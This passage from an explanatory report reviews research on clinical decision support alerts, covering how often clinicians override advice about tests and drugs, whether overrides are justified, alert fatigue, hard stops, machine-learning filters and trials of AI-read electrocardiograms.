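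By this measure, the share of appropriate tests was 21 percentage points higher with the lists than without them. That gain is partly due to the lists and the scoring following the same guidelines, and the score still depended on the reason the doctor had entered. The drop in the number of tests is stronger evidence of an effect. Doctors with the lists ordered about seven fewer tests per request, and the trial found no increase in missed diagnoses.

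## How often is the advice overridden, and are the overrides justified?

Clinicians override between about a third and nearly all of the advice they receive about tests, depending on the advice and on how researchers count overrides. It is harder to tell whether they are right. Experts who reviewed patients' charts have often approved of doctors' overrides of drug warnings, but in a trial of reminders about repeated laboratory tests, fewer than half of the overrides looked justified.

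### What counts as an override

The acceptance rate for the Yale alert about laxatives and *C. difficile* testing fell from 42.3% to 25.4% when Peaper and colleagues counted each interaction by its outcome after five minutes. The override rate was therefore 58% or 75%, depending on the counting method. Only 45% of the interactions led to both an override and a completed test.

The first two rates probably differ partly because the "Remove" button was preselected, so closing the window cancelled the order. Clinicians cancelled the test about 1,430 times, either by choice or by closing the window, but only 654 interactions ended with the order still cancelled. Some clinicians had probably closed the alert without reading it and then had to reorder the test. The five-minute limit is somewhat arbitrary, since a clinician who reordered the test an hour later would still count as having accepted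 the advice.

Some overrides are postponements. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, which clinicians overrode in 742 of 1,243 firings. In 650 of those overrides, clinicians said they were overriding the alert because they planned to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. In another 182 firings, which the study counted separately, clinicians asked for a reminder at the next visit. Later records would be needed to find out how many of these clinicians did what they said they would.

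A clinician may also keep the order but change something else in the patient's care. Weingart, Simchowitz and Shiman (2009), in *Clinicians' Assessments of Electronic Medication Safety Alerts in Ambulatory Care*, surveyed 184 Massachusetts clinicians who prescribed electronically. In the previous month, 63% had responded to a drug alert in some way other than changing the prescription, such as warning the patient about a possible reaction or monitoring them differently. Acceptance rates don't count these responses. However, the clinicians were reporting their own behavior, and users of the HIV reminders mentioned earlier also believed that the advice had affected them when testing had not measurably changed.

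### Who overrode the Yale alert, and why

At Yale, attending physicians, the senior doctors responsible for the patients, accounted for 22.5% of acceptances and 11.3% of overrides. Residents accounted for 39.9% of acceptances and 48.3% of overrides. If these percentages are shares of all acceptances and all overrides, as they appear to be, attendings accepted the advice about 40% of the time, residents about 22%, and physician assistants and advanced practice nurses about 23%. Clinician type was still associated with acceptance after Peaper and colleagues adjusted for the hospital service and the laxative involved.

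Part of the explanation is that residents often had not made the decision to test. The investigators telephoned 100 clinicians after an override, and 28% said that an attending had told them to order the test. Peaper and colleagues suggest that the attending may never have heard about the laxative. To follow the alert, these clinicians would have had to question a superior's instruction.

The other common reasons were clinical. Of the clinicians telephoned, 48% mentioned more frequent or heavier stools and 34% mentioned antibiotics, which make *C. difficile* infection more likely. However, the records showed no significant link between recent use of high-risk antibiotics and overriding the alert. Clinicians may have had other antibiotics in mind, or they may have cited a risk that was equally common among patients whose tests they cancelled.

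The telephone calls also gave a rough test of whether clinicians overrode the alert through inattention. Some clinicians said after the call that they would reconsider, but 56% of the interactions with a call led to a completed test, compared with 60% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If most clinicians had overridden the alert only because they had not read it, the calls should have stopped more tests. But 100 calls are too few to detect a modest effect, and the callers asked for reasons rather than arguing against the test.

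The test results offer some support for the clinicians, because tests ordered immediately after the alert were positive about as often as tests unrelated to it. Either clinicians chose sensibly which alerts to override, or a recent laxative was a weak reason to withhold the test. Yale's laboratory tested for the toxin itself, so a positive result is more meaningful there than in hospitals that test only for the organism's genes. It still does not prove that the infection caused the diarrhoea.

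### Where the 90% figure comes from

The widely quoted claim that clinicians override 90% of alerts comes from studies of drug safety warnings, which appear when a prescription may conflict with an allergy or another drug. In *Physicians' decisions to override computerized drug alerts in primary care* (2003), Saul Weingart and colleagues examined 3,481 consecutive alerts at five practices. Physicians overrode 91.2% of allergy alerts and 89.4% of severe drug interaction alerts.

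*Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* (2009) examined 233,537 alerts shown to 2,872 clinicians in three US states. Clinicians accepted 9.2% of drug interaction alerts and 23.0% of allergy alerts. American Medical News (2009) reported that doctors ignored the alerts 90% of the time, which is accurate for interaction alerts but too high for allergy alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%.

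A major reason for the high rates is that many patients have already taken the drug without trouble. In Weingart's 2003 study, the odds of an override were almost 18 times as high for a renewed prescription as for a new one. Clinicians at one Alabama hospital overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 allergy alerts studied in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026). In 70% of the alerts, the patient had received the same drug before. Only 9.7% of the alerts were for a drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest were for related drugs, such as codeine for a patient with a recorded allergy to morphine.

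These percentages do not apply to advice about tests. In the trial of redundant laboratory tests, clinicians overrode 31% of reminders. Peaper and colleagues cite acceptance of 25% to 32% for soft-stop advisories at other academic centres, so clinicians there overrode about seven in ten. At one American centre, 1% of imaging alerts led to a changed order. Clinicians can therefore override advice about tests as often as drug warnings, or much less often. The usual reason for dismissing a drug warning, that the patient already tolerates the drug, has no close equivalent for a scan.

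A more useful lesson from the drug studies is that clinicians respond to the content of alerts. In the 2009 study, they accepted between 2.2% and 43.1% of severe interaction alerts, depending on the types of drug involved. Two Harvard teaching hospitals had removed many unimportant warnings from the system used in their affiliated practices, and clinicians there accepted 40% of interaction alerts, according to *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*

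### What the scans found when doctors overrode the advice

When a doctor overrides advice against a test, the test result helps show whether the override was justified. Researchers have used results this way in studies of CT scans for pulmonary embolism, where the software applied the Wells score and suggested that low-scoring patients have a D-dimer blood test before any scan.

Yan, Ip and colleagues (2016), in *Yield of CT Pulmonary Angiography in the Emergency Department When Providers Override*, analysed 2,993 scans at one hospital. Doctors overrode the advice in 589 of them, skipping the blood test in 563 cases and scanning despite a normal result in 26. Scans that went against the advice found a clot in 4.2% of cases (25 of 589), compared with 11.2% (270 of 2,404) for scans that followed it. Yan and colleagues concluded that advice doctors can ignore is unlikely to be enough.

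That comparison was biased against the overrides, because every patient in the override group had a low score, while the other group included the patients with high scores. Yan and colleagues found similar results when they compared only low-score patients, but this removes only part of the bias. Doctors who followed the advice scanned low-score patients only if they had a raised D-dimer, which is itself a sign that a clot is more likely. The overriding doctors could therefore have judged patients just as well and still found fewer clots per scan.

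Nobody knows how many of the 563 patients would have had a normal blood test and avoided the scan, because they did not have the test. If 40% would have had a normal result, doctors could have avoided about 225 scans, and most or all of the 25 patients with clots would probably still have had a raised result and a scan. On this evidence, the overrides were probably wasteful more often than dangerous.

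Scanning after a normal D-dimer looks harder to justify, since none of those 26 patients had a clot. But with so few patients, the true rate could still be about one in ten. *Utilization of serum D-dimer assays prior to computed tomography pulmonary angiography scans* reports clinically significant clots in 2.9% of patients with a negative D-dimer, slightly more than in earlier studies.

Among patients already in hospital, the gap was smaller. *Impact of a Clinical Decision Support System on Computed Tomographic Pulmonary Angiogram* (Sharma et al., 2024) found clots in 18.3% of scans that followed the advice and 14.2% of those that did not. Even the lower figure exceeds the yield of scans that followed the advice in Yan's emergency department. Judging from yield whether a scan was justified also requires deciding how probable a clot must be to make scanning worthwhile.

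In Yan's study, 20% of scans went against the advice, and in Sharma's, 44% did. Neither figure is an override rate in the usual sense, because both totals leave out cases where a doctor followed the advice, saw a normal D-dimer and ordered no scan, and include patients with high scores, for whom the software did not advise against a scan.

*Comparing 'clinical hunch' against clinical decision support systems* gives some idea of how well doctors choose patients for the scan without a score. It covered 1,566 emergency patients, all of whom were scanned, and the researchers classed a scan as a hunch if the record mentioned neither a scoring rule nor a D-dimer test. Fifteen per cent of the hunch scans found a clot, against 17% of all the scans. Scans that did not follow the Wells rule found a clot 11% of the time, compared with 19% for those that did. The researchers calculated the scores afterwards,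 so no doctor in this study was overriding a live alert.

This method works only when the advice is not to test. If a doctor ignores a reminder to measure potassium, there is no result to examine, and nobody finds out whether the test would have mattered unless the patient later becomes ill or someone else orders it. This is one reason the evidence on overrides is better for advice to drop a test than for advice to add one.

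### What reviewers of the charts concluded

Another approach is to have experts judge from the patient's chart whether the override was reasonable. Bates, Kuperman and colleagues did this in *A randomized trial of a computer-based intervention* for the 137 reminders about redundant laboratory tests that doctors had overridden. Only 41% of the overrides appeared justified.

Reviewers of drug alerts have often been more lenient. *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2007) reports that the expert panel in Weingart's 2003 study approved 95.6% of the overrides. Poly and colleagues list 63.5% for the same study, but that appears to be the share of alerts, not overrides, that were appropriate, since Weingart's reviewers judged 36.5% of the alerts inappropriate. The two figures can differ because a doctor can reasonably override a valid alert, for example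 when the patient needs the drug and will be closely monitored.

Multiplying the override rate by the share of overrides that reviewers rejected gives a rough count of mistaken refusals.

| Study | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged justified | Unjustified overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bates and colleagues, redundant laboratory tests | 31% | 41% | 19 |
| Weingart's 2003 study, drug alerts | about 90% | 95.6% | 4 |
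| *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, filtered drug alerts | 60% | 68.2% | 19 |

By this count, the study with the highest override rate had the fewest unjustified overrides. The comparison is loose because each team set its own standard for a justified override, and *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* sampled only the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates. Even so, a hospital that ranked its alerts by override rate alone could easily worry about the wrong ones.

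The share of drug interaction overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95% across the studies that Poly and colleagues collected, partly because reviewers used different standards. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, but they were applying the same written criteria, so their agreement does not show that the criteria were right. Many studies accepted a clinician's note that they "will monitor" the patient as a good reason for an override, whether or not the monitoring took place.

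The nearest equivalent for reminders is Persell and colleagues' study of prompts about 16 measures of chronic disease and preventive care. Doctors could record a medical reason why a prompt did not apply to a patient, and a panel reviewed 650 such exceptions. It found 94% of them appropriate, according to Cardiovascular Business' *AIM*. The results might differ elsewhere or if doctors had money at stake, according to Global Family Doctor's *Medical exceptions to quality measures are usually justified*. The panel also reviewed only recorded exceptions, and doctors who ignored a prompt without comment may have had weaker reasons.

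### Careless clinicians, poor advice or missing facts

A high override rate has at least three possible explanations. Clinicians may dismiss good advice without thinking, the advice may be poor, or clinicians may have information about the patient that the software lacks. The first would call for training or stronger alerts, the second for a better rule, and the third for accepting the clinician's decision.

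There is some evidence of carelessness. In the Alabama hospital, clinicians overrode 98.5% of allergy alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions, almost the same share as for milder ones. This suggests that severity hardly affected their decisions, though the rates could also be similar if nearly all the alerts were false alarms. But in the 2009 study, acceptance varied twentyfold between types of drug, which would be hard to explain if clinicians were dismissing every alert without reading it.

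There is stronger evidence that the advice is poor. Most patients in the Alabama study had already received the drug, and the software could have found this in the hospital's own records. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert meant to make hospital doctors check a newly admitted patient's medicines. It also fired by accident when an outpatient clinician opened the record, where overriding it was the only sensible response.

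Missing facts are the hardest to detect, because a reviewer who has only the chart is missing the same facts as the software. The Yale rule considered laxatives, while clinicians discussed how much the diarrhoea had worsened. The Wells score has a similar problem, because 3 of its points depend on the doctor's judgement.

A hospital could separate the three explanations by sampling overrides at random and asking each clinician within minutes what they knew about the patient, as the Yale team did. An independent reviewer would then judge each override from the record alone, then again with the clinician's extra facts. If the override looked right from the record alone, the rule was at fault. If it looked right only with the extra facts, the software lacked information. If it looked wrong both times, the clinician probably made a mistake. For scans, the hospital could also give the recommended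 blood test to a random sample of patients whose clinicians overrode the advice. None of the studies above combined these steps.

### Why a logged reason is weak evidence

Many systems ask clinicians to give a reason for an override. Counting those reasons would be much easier than interviewing clinicians, but clinicians mostly enter them to get past the screen. At six US Veterans Affairs centres, prescribers had to give a reason for overriding critical interaction alerts, but 53% of the entries were blank. The software probably accepted a press of the space bar or enter key. The reviewers in *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* rated only 20% of the responses useful to the pharmacist checking the prescription.

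Giving clinicians a menu of override reasons does not ensure that they record a useful one. In two Saudi hospitals, the most common choice was "physician approved override", which only repeats that an override happened. Clinicians typed their own explanation 13,461 times, and 68% of those entries were nonsense, such as a single letter or a random string of letters, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. Doctors in Alabama told Masud and colleagues that they often anticipated false alarms and picked a meaningless reason, such as the default.

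Plausible entries can also be misleading, especially when the software uses them to judge the order. *Mandatory assignment of modified wells score before CT angiography for pulmonary embolism* (2016) describes an emergency department that required doctors to enter a Wells score before ordering the scan. Over the following months, the recorded scores increasingly justified the scans, so ordering appeared to improve. But neither the number of scans nor the share that found a clot changed significantly. The researchers thought doctors had gradually inflated the scores.

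Typed comments are more useful for finding faults in an alert than for judging the clinician. If twenty people write that an alert fires for patients who have left the hospital, somebody should check the rule, even if hundreds of others typed "ok".

### Following advice that is wrong

Automation bias is the opposite error, relying on a computer's output instead of one's own judgement. A clinician may cancel a needed test because an alert advised it, or fail to order one because no reminder appeared. In the experiment with QMR and Iliad, participants dropped a correct diagnosis after consulting the program in 6% of cases, but the experiment could not show how many of these changes were due to trust in the computer.

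Override rates cannot reveal automation bias, because accepted recommendations count as successes whether or not they were right. Suppose 30 of every 100 alerts give wrong advice. Clinicians in one hospital override exactly those 30, while clinicians in another override 30 at random. On average, the second group rejects nine wrong recommendations and 21 right ones, and follows the other 21 wrong ones. Both hospitals have a 30% override rate, but the second makes an average of 42 errors per 100 alerts and the first makes none.

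To find these errors, researchers need to review accepted advice as carefully as overrides, which they have seldom done. A cancelled test is especially easy to overlook because it produces no result. The four studies mentioned earlier that checked whether cancelling or delaying tests harmed patients found no significant harm. This is reassuring, but the studies covered few systems.

Because some patients on laxatives do have the infection, the Yale team chose a soft stop and counted only laxatives from the previous 24 hours, although some other hospitals look back 48 or 72 hours. A hard stop would probably have lowered the override rate, but it would also have blocked tests for some patients who needed them.

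## What causes alert fatigue, and what reduces it?

Clinicians seem to pay less attention to alerts mainly because they receive too many that are irrelevant or that they have already answered. There is less evidence that a useful alert becomes less effective simply because it has been appearing for months. Hospitals can remove many alerts fairly easily, but few have checked whether clinicians then respond better to the rest.

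### Overload and desensitisation

Alert fatigue is a decline in attention to alerts. It has two main explanations, which Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, call cognitive overload and desensitisation. In the first, clinicians receive more messages than they have time to sort, so they dismiss useful ones along with useless ones. In the second, clinicians pay the most attention to an alert when it is new and respond less as they get used to it.

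If overload causes alert fatigue, a hospital should remove uninformative alerts or simplify clinicians' work. If desensitisation causes it, the hospital should retire old alerts or change their appearance so that they seem new.

Ancker and colleagues tested both accounts using the records of 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York City, from January 2010 to June 2013. The clinicians received about 1.27 million best practice advisories, which were reminders about care such as vaccines, cancer screening and overdue diabetes tests. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 of these reminders a year and accepted about 19% of them. The clinicians also received 326,203 drug alerts, but these are less informative because clinicians accepted under 1% of them.

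If overload caused alert fatigue, clinicians with more patients, more complicated patients, more alerts per visit or more repeated alerts should have accepted a smaller share of their alerts. A repeat was the same alert for the same patient within a year. Ancker and colleagues treated repeats as a rough sign of low value because they could not read more than a million alerts to judge which were useful.

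The number of patients or visits made no difference to how often clinicians accepted reminders. But each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% relative fall in acceptance, and each five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that were repeats with a 10% fall. Clinicians who received more reminders per visit than the median accepted 15.8% of them, compared with 26.7% for the rest. Clinicians with more complicated patients also accepted fewer, although this association narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment.

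These results fit the overload account, but they also fit the simpler explanation that clinicians have time for only so much preventive care in a visit, however carefully they read the screen. For example, a clinician who receives three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them takes 0.6 actions per visit. If a fourth reminder lowers the acceptance rate by a relative 30%, to 14%, the clinician takes 0.56 actions per visit, so the extra reminder adds nothing.

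It is also unclear whether repeating a reminder causes fatigue. When clinicians had overridden the first reminder for a patient, they overrode 87.9% of the later ones, compared with 51.9% when they had accepted the first. Some clinicians may have stopped reading the reminders, but a patient who refused a mammogram once may well refuse it again. Contrary to the overload explanation, clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders. Ancker and colleagues suspected that an unmeasured difference between the clinicians' patients explained this.

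To test desensitisation, researchers followed six newly introduced reminders for at least six months each. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65. It probably fell because more patients had been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. Six reminders are a small sample. The clinicians also already received thousands of alerts a year, so they may have been desensitised to alerts in general before any of the six appeared.

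### Why most alerts about a rare need are wrong

When few patients need a test, most alerts recommending it can be wrong, just as positive results for a rare disease are often false. Suppose 2% of 1,000 patients need a test, and the alert rule is 90% sensitive and 90% specific. The rule will produce 18 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so about 84% of its alerts will be wrong.

A clinician who judged all these alerts correctly would override 84% of them. The table compares other rules for the same 1,000 patients.

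| Sensitivity | Specificity | Alerts | Correct alerts | Share correct | Patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 116 | 18 | 16% | 2 |
| 100% | 90% | 118 | 20 | 17% | 0 |
| 90% | 99% | 28 | 18 | 65% | 2 |
| 70% | 99% | 24 | 14 | 59% | 6 |

Catching every patient who needs the test barely increases the share of alerts that are correct, while raising specificity to 99% quadruples it. In practice, making a rule more specific usually makes it less sensitive, as in the last row. That rule misses four more patients than the original, so it helps only if clinicians follow a larger share of its correct alerts. If they followed 25% of the original rule's correct alerts, 4.5 patients who need the test would get it. With the more specific rule, they would have to follow over 32% of the correct alerts to exceed that number.

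Ancker and colleagues cite research on alarms outside medicine that found false alarms make people less responsive. People may respond to alarms about as often as the alarms turn out to be real, which is called probability matching. A clinician who did this with the 116 alerts, following 16% of them without reading them, would order the test for only about three of the 18 patients who needed it.

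### Does the response fade over time?

Some of the clearest evidence that physicians respond less to alerts over time comes from an alert that asked them to refer patients to a clinical trial. *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (Embi and Leonard, 2012) followed 178 physicians for 36 weeks. They responded to about half of the alerts at first, and the response rate then fell by 2.7% every two weeks, according to Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials*. It was still between 30% and 40% at the end. Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations* adds that referrals fell faster than responses. Desensitisation would explain this gradual fall, but physicians may also have run out of suitable patients to refer.

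The benefit of reminders also faded in the Veterans Affairs trial. According to a VA press release, the researchers thought residents might have neglected the reminders because of competing demands on their time. If so, overload caused a decline that looks like desensitisation.

The longest record, from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, shows no decline in clinicians' response to an alert. *Long-term Utility of Clinical Nudges within Clostridioides difficile Diagnostic Stewardship* (Long, Fleece and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract, analysed 44,677 hospital tests for *C. difficile* ordered over ten years. In 2016 the hospital added a pop-up message that appeared when a patient had received a laxative in the previous 48 hours, and testing fell markedly. From 2017, clinicians had to either cancel the test or acknowledge that a "positive result will be of no value". They overrode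 this message 57% of the time on average, with no significant change over the years.

This is good evidence that an alert can keep the same effect for years across a whole hospital. It is weaker evidence of what happens to one clinician who sees the same alert again and again. Fifty clinicians, 2.5% of the total, triggered a fifth of the pop-ups, so there were about 2,000 clinicians in all. Judging from the 9,231 cases that Long and colleagues report, the others each saw the message only about four to seven times in roughly eight years, which is hardly enough to tire of it. Residents also leave after a few years, so new arrivals could hide a decline among those who stay.

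Clinicians overrode the message 62.0% of the time in intensive care units and 56.1% of the time on ordinary wards. Intensive care staff may be more overloaded, but they may also have better reasons to test. Clinicians with higher override rates tended to have a lower share of positive tests, which suggests that some overrides were poorly judged. The message was also probably too strong, because 7.0% of the tests that triggered it were positive, not far below the 8.5% among other patients.

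### When high override rates are the only evidence

A high override rate alone does not show that clinicians have alert fatigue, though many writers infer it from one. Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu (2026), in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, make high override rates part of their definition of alert fatigue. By that definition, a clinician who correctly dismissed the 98 wrong alerts in the worked example would have alert fatigue. *Reducing Alert Fatigue by Sharing Low-Level Alerts With Patients* more usefully defines it as a mental state in which alerts take so much time and energy that clinicians unjustifiably ignore relevant and irrelevant ones.

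People can also ignore alerts without feeling tired of them. In the interview study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), one participant said staff did not rely on alerts because the record system gave no effective ones, "so there's no fatigue involved". Cutting the number of alerts would not by itself lead this participant to rely on them.

The evidence linking override rates to the number of alerts is mixed too. Ancker and colleagues cite an influential review of drug alerts and a later study that found no relationship between the two. They also cite studies that measured attention more directly and support the overload account. In a randomised trial of public health messages, the odds that recipients remembered a message's content fell by 41% for each additional message per week. In a study of drug interaction alerts, the only factor linked to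 overrides that experts judged inappropriate was the number of less important alerts that arrived at the same time.

### Removing and retuning alerts

In early 2020, Vanderbilt University Medical Center had 419 alerts in use, which fired 488,425 times a week. Clinicians accepted 1.5% of all alerts and 9.1% of the interruptive ones. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo et al., 2022) describes a contest called Clickbusters, in which the hospital recruited clinicians and other staff to review the alerts. Participants chose an alert, checked who received it, read their override comments, reviewed the medical evidence and proposed changes. They earned points for each improvement, and the winners received a trophy.

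In two rounds of about three months each, 24 participants reviewed 84 alerts. The hospital switched off ten, changed 42 and left 32 alone. The number of alerts fell by 71,227 a week, or about 15%. A single unnecessary alert about chronic care management accounted for 40,813 of these, more than half of the drop, so other hospitals might do best to start with the few alerts that fire most often. Some participants spent as little as two hours on the work, while others spent 20 or more.

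The results do not show that alert fatigue fell. More than 90% of Vanderbilt's alerts did not interrupt anyone to begin with, and McCoy and colleagues do not report whether clinicians accepted more of the remaining alerts.

A lower override rate would not have settled the question either, because removing alerts that clinicians always override lowers the rate even if their behaviour stays the same. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital removed irrelevant drug alerts. Suppose the pharmacists had received 1,000 alerts and accepted 70. If the hospital then removed 500 that they always overrode, they would still accept 70, now out of 500, and the override rate would be 86%. To find out whether attention has improved, a hospital should count how many correct alerts clinicians follow before and after the change, leaving out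 the alerts it removed.

Some trial evidence supports tailoring advice more closely to the patient. *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions* (Van de Velde, Heselmans et al., 2018) covers 66 studies that directly compared decision support with and without some feature. Using more of the patient's data to tailor the advice raised adherence to recommended care by 6.2 percentage points in one study and by a median of 3.0 points in three others. This fits the base-rate arithmetic, since extra patient data can make a rule more specific.

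Repeating alerts less often is another promising remedy, but the evidence for it is indirect. Ancker and colleagues recommend it based on their observational results. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found that clinicians who postponed an alert about smoking saved no time compared with those who completed it, partly because the alert came back. It suggests a longer interval before the alert returns, or a limit of two or three appearances per visit.

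Redesigning an alert can also help. *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices* reports a randomised trial that compared a commercial alert recommending beta-blockers, a type of heart drug, with a redesigned version. Clinicians did more than dismiss the alert in 66 of 106 cases (62%) with the redesigned version and 17 of 59 (29%) with the commercial one. They prescribed the drug after only 15 of the redesigned alerts (about one in seven) and none of the commercial ones. The trial was small, and the alerts recommended a treatment rather than a test.

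### Interrupting clinicians less often

Replacing pop-ups with quieter messages would annoy clinicians less, but the trials suggest they would miss more of the advice. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* describes a 2025 randomised trial of 596 visits by patients whom a statistical model had rated at high risk of attempting suicide. Pop-ups prompted clinicians to assess the risk in person significantly more often than non-interruptive messages did. Clinicians in the smoking study were also much more responsive to interruptive alerts.

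The evidence for quieter messages is weaker. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review, found that every study of passive drug alerts reported positive results, but none was randomised. Randomised trials supported only interruptive alerts. Giving advice only when clinicians ask for it would probably be even less effective. Van de Velde and colleagues found three studies in which providing advice automatically instead of on request raised adherence by a median of 22 points, the largest effect in their review.

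Each interruption takes little time. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) cites a large academic health system where interruptive alerts to hospital staff fired 53,106 times a month and took about 71 hours in total, or roughly five seconds each. The alerts probably do more harm by breaking clinicians' concentration, and possibly by making them less attentive to the next alert, and the 71 hours don't include either effect.

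A common compromise is to sort alerts into tiers, so that only those for the most dangerous situations interrupt the clinician and the rest appear on the screen without interrupting. Alruwaili and colleagues found that tiering had been shown to be feasible only at single sites. Hospitals must also agree on which alerts belong in the top tier, and McCoy and colleagues blame a lack of consensus for many organisations' failure to turn off or change alerts.

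Tiers pose a particular problem for advice about tests. A cholesterol check that is a month overdue is not urgent, so it belongs in a lower tier, where clinicians are more likely to overlook it. Better timing may help. In the interview study, participants said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another reason. Most of the reminders that Ancker and colleagues studied appeared at that moment. A reminder that appears when the clinician is already ordering blood tests would interrupt less and be easier to act on, although none of these studies compared the two timings.

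### Asking for a reason

Requiring clinicians to give a reason for an override should make them stop and think. In *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems*, Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues (2013) used meta-regression to compare the results of 162 trials and see which features the successful systems had in common. Systems with this requirement had 11 times higher odds of success than systems without it (95% confidence interval 2 to 64).

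Van de Velde and colleagues looked instead at studies that compared the same kind of system with and without a required response. They found an improvement of 0.1 points in one study and a median loss of 2 points in three others, and rated the certainty of this evidence as low.

The direct comparisons are more convincing, even though there were only four. Successful systems often have several features, and a meta-regression cannot easily separate their effects. For example, a hospital that makes doctors explain their overrides may also care more about the advice, choose it better or train staff to use it. The very wide confidence interval also suggests that few of the 162 trials tested systems with this requirement.

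Requiring clinicians to give a reason for dismissing an alert may work in some places. Litzelman, Dittus and Miller, in *Requiring physicians to respond to computerized reminders improves their compliance*, found a benefit for preventive care in Indiana, where McDonald's group had developed its reminders and physicians were used to them. Elsewhere, clinicians have often typed nonsense to get past the question, so asking for a reason on every alert mostly makes alerts more work to dismiss.

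### Hard stops and their harms

A hard stop changes behaviour much more than a message does. The best-known trial, at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia, studied alerts about a drug combination, not a diagnostic test. Warfarin, a blood thinner, can cause dangerous bleeding when taken with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. One group of clinicians received a "nearly hard stop" alert and had to call the pharmacy to continue with the prescription, according to HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*. The other group saw an ordinary warning that they could easily override.

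According to Penn Medicine, prescribers did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57.2% of the hard-stop alerts, compared with 13.5% of the ordinary warnings. But the university's review board ended the trial after about six months because four patients in the hard-stop group had been late to receive a drug they needed. None of them was harmed.

The hard stop prevented about 44 more reorders per 100 alerts than the ordinary warning, and caused about two delays per 100. Whether the benefit outweighed the harm depends on how many of the prevented combinations would have caused bleeding, which the trial was not designed to measure. The delays show that some prescriptions the software flagged as errors were right for those patients.

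Whether a hard stop on test ordering does more good than harm depends on the advice it enforces. A hard stop on a repeated blood test is fairly safe because the earlier result is already in the record. A hard stop on a *C. difficile* test could delay treatment for a contagious and sometimes fatal infection. In the worked example, a hard stop that forced clinicians to order the recommended test would lead to 98 unneeded tests and 18 needed ones. Hospitals should therefore reserve hard stops for rules that are rarely wrong, and give clinicians a quick way around them, such as a phone line that someone answers at night.

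### Machine-learning filters

A machine-learning filter is designed to hide alerts that are probably irrelevant to a particular patient. In the worked example, a filter that removed 90% of the wrong alerts and kept all the correct ones would leave 28 alerts, 18 of them correct. A real filter would also remove some correct alerts.

Developers may train the filter to hide alerts that clinicians are likely to override, because clinicians' past responses are the easiest data to obtain. This would lower the override rate and reduce interruptions. But if clinicians have been wrongly dismissing reminders about kidney tests, for example, the filter would learn to hide those reminders and perpetuate the mistake. Training it on whether patients turned out to need the test would avoid this, but that information is missing whenever nobody did the test.

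Alruwaili and colleagues found that these filters, like tiers, had been shown feasible only at single sites, and they call for multi-site randomised trials that measure harm from drugs. The suicide screening trial suggests that selecting patients better will not be enough on its own, because a model had already picked out high-risk patients in both groups and clinicians still responded less when the message did not interrupt them.

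## Do recommended tests lead to better diagnoses and health?

Software that recommends tests has helped clinicians make a few more diagnoses, but researchers have rarely shown that patients are healthier as a result. In two trials, clinicians who received AI readings of electrocardiograms found more patients with weak hearts, and in a third, fewer patients died when doctors received alerts based on these readings. Alerts about failing kidneys led to more tests but did not improve patients' health, and at two hospitals more patients died when their doctors received the alerts.

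### Why a completed test may not help

A test improves a patient's health only if it gives the doctor new information, that information changes a decision, and the new decision matters to the patient. For example, a potassium test helps someone on a diuretic if their potassium is low, nobody knew, and a supplement then prevents an abnormal heart rhythm. Most results are normal and change nothing. This is probably why the trials that Kwan and colleagues pooled found a modest increase in test ordering but almost no improvement in clinical outcomes.

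A new diagnosis is better evidence than a completed test that a recommendation helped, but it may not improve the patient's health. The doctor might have found the disease a month later anyway, or there may be no good treatment for it.

### Finding weak hearts from a routine trace

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. The ejection fraction is the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. Doctors cannot reliably recognise a low ejection fraction from an ECG, but a trained model can estimate how likely it is, and an ultrasound of the heart can then confirm it. Patients with the condition may have no symptoms at first, and established drugs can delay heart failure, so a recommended ultrasound has a fair chance of producing a new and useful result.

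*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (Yao et al., 2021) reports the EAGLE trial, which randomised 120 primary care teams in the American Midwest to see AI readings of ECGs or not. The software read the ECGs of 22,641 adults without known heart failure and rated 6% of them positive. When a reading was positive, clinicians in the AI group received an email suggesting that they consider an ultrasound. According to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, they received another email if they neither ordered an ultrasound nor gave a reason for not ordering one.

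| EAGLE result | With AI readings | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound after a positive reading | 49.6% | 38.1% |
| Ultrasound after a negative reading | 17.3% | 17.0% |
| New diagnosis after a positive reading | 19.5% | 14.5% |
| New diagnosis, all patients | 2.1% | 1.6% |

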